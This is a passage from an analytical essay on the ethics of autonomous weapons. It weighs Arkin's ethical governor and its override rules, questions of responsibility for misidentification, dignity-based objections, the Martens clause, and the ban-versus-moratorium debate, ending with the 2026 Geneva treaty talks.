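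An operator can also override the governor during a mission. One person can immediately stop an attack that the governor has permitted. But two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must enter separate codes to fire a weapon that the governor has blocked. The program lists each prohibition they would violate and explains why, and the operator must check off each one. The system then logs the override and notifies legal counsel in the US military and international authorities.

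After such an override, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the people who overrode the governor, and no longer as autonomous. Those people must accept all responsibility for what follows. Arkin and colleagues allow for overrides because Walzer thought an "imminent catastrophe" could justify breaking the law of war. But they add that it may be wiser to leave the option out, so that the system can only err by not firing.

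For overrides, this is a good answer to Sparrow. Two identifiable people have knowingly fired a weapon that the governor had blocked, and there is a record of it. It is less clear what the ordinary procedure achieves. In the group's feasibility test, an experimenter played a user new to the system and prepared two missions. One was the gathering in the cemetery, and the other was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb and the pilot then receives an order to kill the wounded one. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. The test did not measure whether operators understood those rules or obeyed them more often after reading them, which is a serious omission because people routinely accept software terms without reading them.

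### A signature and a wedding party

Suppose an operator sends a robot to attack gatherings of enemy fighters inside a defined zone. She reads every screen carefully and types her name. Hours later, the robot's perception system mistakes a wedding party, where men are firing rifles into the air, for a gathering of fighters. The governor assumes that perception is accurate, so it treats the guests as an identified target. No prohibition applies, and there is an obligation to fire. The damage estimator predicts no civilian deaths because the system has labeled everyone present a fighter, and the robot attacks.

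Investigators could learn from the records who approved the mission and which rules were active. But legal counsel would not be notified, because the message goes out only after an override and there was none in this case.

Arkin and colleagues hold the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot responsible, because they "controlled its beliefs". That is plausible for coded rules, which people can read and correct, but not for the belief that the wedding guests were fighters, which no person put into the machine. The group expressly excludes learning robots from its claim, but a modern perception system would almost certainly learn from examples. The governor would then get its facts from a component with the unpredictability that Matthias described, even if the governor itself never learned.

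The operator's signature assigns her the blame, but that is not fair if everyone took reasonable care. Agreeing beforehand to take the blame for an error does not make her guilty of it. She accepted the rules, and the rules worked as written. None of the five steps requires the program to display how often the perception system mistakes civilians for fighters. She would deserve blame for recklessness if she had known that the system often fails when civilians fire guns in celebration and had launched the machine over a wedding anyway. The engineers would deserve blame if they had hidden test results about this failure.

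She or her army could still fairly take on lesser duties by signing, such as explaining the strike and compensating the families. Asaro similarly argues that people who must approve targets without enough time or information are less responsible for the results, though we still hold them accountable. He thinks it is irresponsible to design a system that puts them in that position, and he would require an informed human decision before every use of lethal force. That might have saved the wedding guests, if the person deciding could see more than the robot's label. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who relies on an AI to mark targets as friend or foe raises much the same problem of responsibility.

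A human pilot could also mistake a wedding party for fighters, and if the mistake was honest and reasonable, it would generally not be a war crime. So an occasional death for which nobody is to blame can't be enough to rule out a weapon, as Sparrow's own allowance for accidents implies. Arkin and colleagues call the problem of responsibility "solvable" with the advisor, but they are closer to the truth when they say it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve all of it.

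### Blame and risk

Simpson and Müller argue that the crucial moral question is whether robots distribute the risk of death fairly, not who is responsible. They begin with how we assign blame when a bridge collapses. We blame the driver who took a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons, or the engineer who put too much sand in the concrete. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

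They would treat armed robots the same way. Regulators would decide how reliably a robot must avoid attacking civilians, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only under the approved conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, a robot might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame.

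Simpson and Müller accept such deaths on two conditions. The robots must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. Unlike Arkin, they do not rest the case on the total number of lives saved. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. Three policies could reduce that number:

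| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before to protect the rest. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller think suitable robots would resemble G, because the attacking country's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they do now. They conclude that governments should regulate these weapons rather than ban them.

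This account provides a standard that the signature lacked. If the perception system had passed demanding tests, the wedding deaths could be nobody's fault, although the army might still owe compensation. If regulators had approved the robot without testing it properly, they would share the blame.

But whether robots resemble policy G depends on whom their errors put at risk. Suppose a robot kills fewer civilians overall than soldiers would but is worse at recognizing weddings. Wedding guests who fire rifles in celebration would then face more risk so that others could face less, as under policy F. Simpson and Müller require that a policy be justifiable to each person it endangers, so a low average error rate would not be enough. They also acknowledge that robots might make it too easy to go to war, in which case civilians could be in more danger overall even if each war were safer for them.

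## Human dignity and the demand for a ban

Several critics object to a machine deciding to kill a person, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows it to kill. They would still object if engineers solved every problem described so far, so that the robot's perception was accurate, its governor blocked every unlawful attack, and a named officer answered for whatever it did. They usually express this objection in terms of human dignity, the worth that every person has simply as a person.

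The dignity objection does not depend on the governor making mistakes, so no test of the governor could answer it. The objection also applies to enemy soldiers, whom Arkin leaves out when he argues for robots that kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

### Asaro on delegating the decision

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks it should not, however well it performs.

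He compares war with the courts. Even if a computer reached better verdicts than judges, Asaro would not let it replace them, because due process includes the right to question the rules, to dispute whether they fit the case, and to appeal to another person's understanding. His argument about killing in war runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid killing arbitrarily, someone must consider the lives at stake and judge that there is good reason to take them. A calculation is not enough.
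3. A commander can pass this duty to a subordinate, but only because the subordinate is also a responsible person, whom the commander must then supervise.
4. A machine is not a responsible person, so nobody may pass the duty to it.

The second step is the most doubtful. Asaro calls a decision arbitrary if nobody able to weigh the reasons has weighed them. In ordinary speech, an arbitrary decision is one made on a whim, and a governor that applies the same written rules to everyone is less arbitrary in that sense than a panicking soldier.

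The analogy with courts is also limited. A defendant can present evidence and appeal, but a soldier under artillery fire can do neither, even when humans are firing. At most, somebody has considered whether to shell the place where he is. If that is enough, an officer who sends a robot to attack the troops in a defined area has arguably made a similar decision. Asaro would disagree, because the robot still chooses whom to attack and when. The dispute is therefore about how specific the human decision must be, which a ban on arbitrary killing doesn't settle.

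Asaro's practical argument is stronger. If a program could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, an army could use it to advise soldiers. Remote control also keeps operators out of danger, which removes some of the fear that leads to mistakes. Arkin therefore has to show that giving the machine authority to fire would itself save lives, beyond those saved by its accuracy.

An army could go further and require both the governor and a person to approve each attack. The governor could still block every attack it would have blocked on its own, and the person might catch some of its errors. Requiring both approvals would cause delays, which matter for a missile defense system or a submarine out of radio contact. But when a drone over a town has a working link, it's hard to see what civilians would gain from removing the person. Arkin wrote in 2015 that he would welcome programs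 that give soldiers ethical advice, but he presented them as one approach among several.

### Acting morally and being moral

Asaro's argument is about who may hold the authority to kill. Johnson and Axinn (2014), in *Acting vs. being moral*, start instead from what a machine is. They accept that a robot might act in ways we would call moral in a person, either by imitating its makers or by following their instructions. But they argue that the robot could not be moral, and that no test of its behavior could fully establish that it was. In their view, how someone reaches an answer to a moral question matters more than the answer. As evidence, they note that ethicists disagree about the right answers to many such questions.

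They conclude that some decisions are so deeply moral that nobody may delegate them to a machine, "no matter how advanced it appears". They treat legality as a separate question, which depends on the laws that political leaders have agreed on. A governor that enforced the law of war perfectly would therefore not satisfy them.

Arkin could accept most of this, since he has never claimed that his robots would be moral agents. But he would reject the step from "a machine cannot be moral" to "a machine may not decide". People already let machines make some life-or-death decisions. An automated defibrillator analyzes a patient's heartbeat and determines whether to give a shock, and nobody thinks this insults the patient. Johnson and Axinn can reply that the defibrillator is meant to save the patient. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the objection depend on something special about killing,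 which a machine's inability to be moral doesn't explain.

Human Rights Watch (2014) argued that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one, so letting it decide to kill conflicts with human dignity. It added in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the algorithms would dehumanize people by treating them as data sets. The point about data applies to much of modern war, since an artillery officer may know the people he is shelling only as a set of coordinates.

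Human Rights Watch's appeal to compassion is harder to dismiss. A sniper may see an enemy soldier hanging up his laundry and decide not to shoot him, even though the law allows it. The governor cannot make that choice, so the robot fires if an attack passes its checks. Programmers could add rules against shooting in such cases, but only for situations they had thought of. An army of such robots might commit fewer crimes than human soldiers and also show less mercy. Arkin's baseline would include the crimes but not the lawful killings that a soldier would have chosen not to carry out.

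### Sparrow on respect for the enemy

Sparrow looks for the source of the objection in the ethics of war. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at them "as a subject". On this view, even enemies in battle must relate to each other as persons, which is compatible with killing. A soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked, and so recognizes their humanity.

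This relationship seems to be missing when a robot chooses the target. Sparrow argues that, in a fundamental sense, nobody has decided that the person under attack should die. This would be true no matter how accurately the robot chose.

But Sparrow then raises a serious difficulty for this argument: it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relationship is between the officer and the people who die. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away usually doesn't know either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible with a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

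Sparrow also notes that the more advocates of autonomous weapons praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to regard the robot as a mere tool that carries out an officer's intentions. This is a fair challenge to Arkin, who emphasizes how well robots might decide but treats them like any other weapon when assigning responsibility. Still, a tool can be complicated without being a person, and Sparrow himself expects that at least some of the weapons now in development will have no agency.

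In his remaining argument, Sparrow appeals to convention. Whether an act counts as humane treatment of a prisoner, or as desecration of a corpse, depends partly on what people at the time understand the act to mean. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead soldier feels no pain. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he thinks the best explanation is that most people consider such killing deeply disrespectful. If so, an officer who sends a robot to kill shows disrespect even if the robot is only a tool.

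Defenders reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that in the robot's case the officer has launched a robot, not a missile, so the robot is the weapon we should judge.

That answer is consistent, but Sparrow's use of the survey is less convincing. People may oppose killer robots because they expect them to malfunction or because they have seen frightening films, and we cannot tell which from their hostility alone. Attitudes might also change once the weapons become familiar. Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer" but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

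The comparison with corpses is also limited because leaving a dead enemy's body alone kills no one, while refusing to use robots might lead to many deaths if Arkin is right that they could spare civilians. A shared sense of what is respectful is a good reason to give up a weapon with no humanitarian benefit, but a much weaker reason to accept avoidable civilian deaths. A robot might also seem to behave more respectfully than humans using some methods of war. It could approach an enemy position, demand surrender and wait for an answer at its own risk, while a human gun crew would shell the position from miles away.

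### Arkin's replies

Arkin has written about the dignity of people who live with robots or receive care from them, including the elderly, children and the war wounded, but not about the dignity of the people his military robots would target. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin and colleagues, lists the risks to dignity as loss of autonomy, loss of privacy, strong or continued pain, and damage to self-respect or personal identity. The group proposed adapting the governor to guard against these harms. Arkin therefore treats dignity as something a robot can respect by behaving correctly. Johnson and Axinn deny that this is possible when a robot decides to kill.

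Arkin comes closer to the objection in his 2013 essay. Critics often say that war is "an inherently human endeavor", and he replies that atrocities are then inherently human too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human involvement makes war more decent, but it does not answer Asaro. He can accept that soldiers commit atrocities and still hold that a person must make the decision, just as few people conclude from injustices in court that courts should do without judges.

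Arkin also dismisses arguments "based on horror and Hollywood" when civilian lives are at stake. Some campaigning relies on frightening images, but Asaro's and Sparrow's arguments don't. Arkin appeals to emotion as well, urging fellow researchers not to turn their backs on innocent people trapped in war. His appeal is legitimate, but it leaves him with poor grounds for rejecting the other side's arguments as emotional.

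Arkin's best reply is that saving civilians matters more than who makes the decision. If a robot would save a family that soldiers would have killed, it is hard to tell that family that an enemy soldier's dignity required the more dangerous option. But nobody has shown that robots would save lives, and Asaro's proposal might save the same family while leaving the decision to a person. The reply would be decisive only where robots had been shown to do better and a human decision would come too late.

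Arkin would keep people involved by using robots alongside soldiers and letting humans override the robots during a mission. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020), he gave a moral reason for keeping soldiers on the battlefield, so that "we don't forget how truly horrible war is". None of this would satisfy Asaro, because a person who can stop an attack has not necessarily decided to make it.

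### The Martens clause

Human Rights Watch connects dignity to existing law through the Martens clause. Where no specific rule applies, the clause protects civilians and combatants through "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate both, because they would lack the compassion that leads people to treat each other humanely and because faith leaders, scientists, governments and members of the public have spoken against them.

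Arkin accepts that someone could argue that the weapons violate the public conscience, but he calls this a difficult course until lawyers agree on what the phrase means. He is right that it would be hard to prove the weapons are already illegal on this basis. Public opposition is evidence about the public conscience, but the clause doesn't specify how much opposition is enough or whose opinion counts.

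Arkin's objection that the meaning of the Martens clause is uncertain weakens the claim that the law already forbids these weapons much more than it weakens the case for a new treaty banning them. Human Rights Watch argues that such a treaty would fill the gap in the law that makes the clause relevant. Governments can write one without first agreeing on what the clause means.

### Ban or moratorium

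Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch and Arkin debated whether to ban fully autonomous weapons in the December 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Goose wanted a treaty forbidding their development, production and use and requiring meaningful human control over decisions to target and kill. Arkin wanted a moratorium, at least until governments had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the weapons could protect civilians.

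Besides appealing to dignity, Goose warned of an arms race, of dictators using the weapons for repression, and of leaders going to war more readily because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. These arguments don't depend on any theory of respect, and more accurate robots might make the last danger worse. Sparrow points out, however, that remotely piloted weapons also raise the worry about going to war too easily.

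Goose acknowledged that technology might eventually solve the problems, but he argued that because nobody could prove it would, governments should act before the harm occurs. His model was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted after initial opposition from the United States and others. Arkin answered that a preemptive ban ignores the people human soldiers are killing now.

Both kinds of mistake would cost lives, but a mistaken ban would be easier to correct. Governments could amend a treaty if research later showed that robots protected civilians, but they could not easily recall weapons that had spread around the world. This supports Goose's case for a ban, though less than he suggests, because a ban might also stop the research that would reveal the mistake. He would forbid any research explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons, which would include Arkin's work on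 the governor, even though similar software could advise a human operator.

Arkin's position has a related problem. In 2015 he supported a moratorium on both "development and deployment" while calling for a robust research program, but researchers could not show that a weapon protects civilians without developing much of it. He was clearer in a 2020 article, where he argued that research should continue but that armies should not use the weapons until humanitarian benefits have been demonstrated. If the technology cannot reduce harm to civilians, he wrote, "then indeed it should be banned". But he set no deadline for finding out and no threshold for success, so supporters of the weapons could always ask for more time.

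Arkin also doubts that a ban would work. In 2013 he called one seemingly unenforceable and recalled that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. Enforcement would be difficult, since a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ mostly in their software. But a government willing to cheat on a ban could also cheat on a moratorium, and Arkin himself finds it hard to imagine governments adopting a moratorium. An imperfect ban can also be useful. Asaro notes that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons but made them less profitable to produce and costlier to use.

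Goose and Arkin agree that armies should not field these weapons yet. Arkin has also said that he would not oppose removing them from the battlefield "if international society so deems it fit". This brings him closer to Sparrow than he appears in their dispute, because Sparrow's surviving argument depends on what people collectively regard as an acceptable way to kill. Asaro, Johnson and Axinn would want a ban even if international society disagreed.

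### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states had earlier added a ban on blinding lasers. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch urged governments to aim to negotiate a new treaty in 2026.

Support for international rules was broad by late 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29, 2026. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had just proposed that states negotiate a treaty for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft by 2028. Midway through the November conference that was to decide on the next step, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on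 autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on November 21 with a weaker agreement to begin work on international rules, leaving open whether they would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states wanted a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) noted that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that talks would continue until 2028.

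The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate among themselves instead, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Goose argued in 2015 that a ban can influence even countries outside it, because they risk condemnation if they use the weapon. But Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, so condemnation may not restrain a major power at war.
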